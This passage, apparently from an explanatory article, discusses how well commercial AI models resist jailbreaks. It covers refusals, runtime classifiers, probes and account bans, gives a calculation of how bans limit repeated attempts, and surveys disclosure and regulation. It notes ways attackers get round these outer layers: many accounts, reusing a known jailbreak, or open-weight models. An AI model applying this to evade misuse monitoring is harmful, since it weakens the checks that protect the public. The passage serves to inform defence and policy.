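A laboratory attacker can usually try again as often as the budget permits, while a criminal using a commercial service may lose the account. OpenAI describes three layers of defence: the model's own refusals, classifiers that monitor the system as it runs, and later checks that detect and disrupt misuse. Its published jailbreak scores for Astra exclude the last two layers. Astra also becomes more cautious with accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Google detects misuse of Gemini with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and need little compute.

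A simple calculation shows how much the outer layers could matter. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success, and each failure has a chance d of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If the chance of success per attempt, p, is 0.3%, about GPT-6.1 Terra's rate in the contest, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts without being banned would succeed 95% of the time. If each attempt also carries a 5% chance of a ban, d (an invented figure), an attacker with one account would succeed only about 6% of the time and would need around 50 accounts to reach 95% again. Making accounts harder to open could therefore provide a lot of protection that would not be measured by any test of the model. But bans do not stop someone who has found a reliable jailbreak elsewhere and needs only one attempt, or anyone running an open-weight model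 on their own computer.

Monitoring also catches people who mean no harm, as Limbach and colleagues found when OpenAI suspended their account. To a company, a safety researcher running thousands of jailbreak attempts looks much like a criminal doing the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They want something like the system software companies use for disclosing security flaws.

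OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. This is a sensible way to stop old weaknesses from returning, but a high score is no evidence of resistance to new attacks. Because developers patch known jailbreaks, a score measured before release may understate how well the model resists them by the time people use it. The score may also overstate resistance to jailbreaks that nobody had found when it was measured.

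### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing with state-of-the-art methods. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. New York has passed a similar law. None of these laws sets a maximum attack success rate, a minimum budget for the attacker or a standard way to judge whether an attack succeeded. A developer that tested a model with a few hundred old jailbreak prompts would struggle to call that state of the art in Europe, but regulators have no agreed figure to hold it to.
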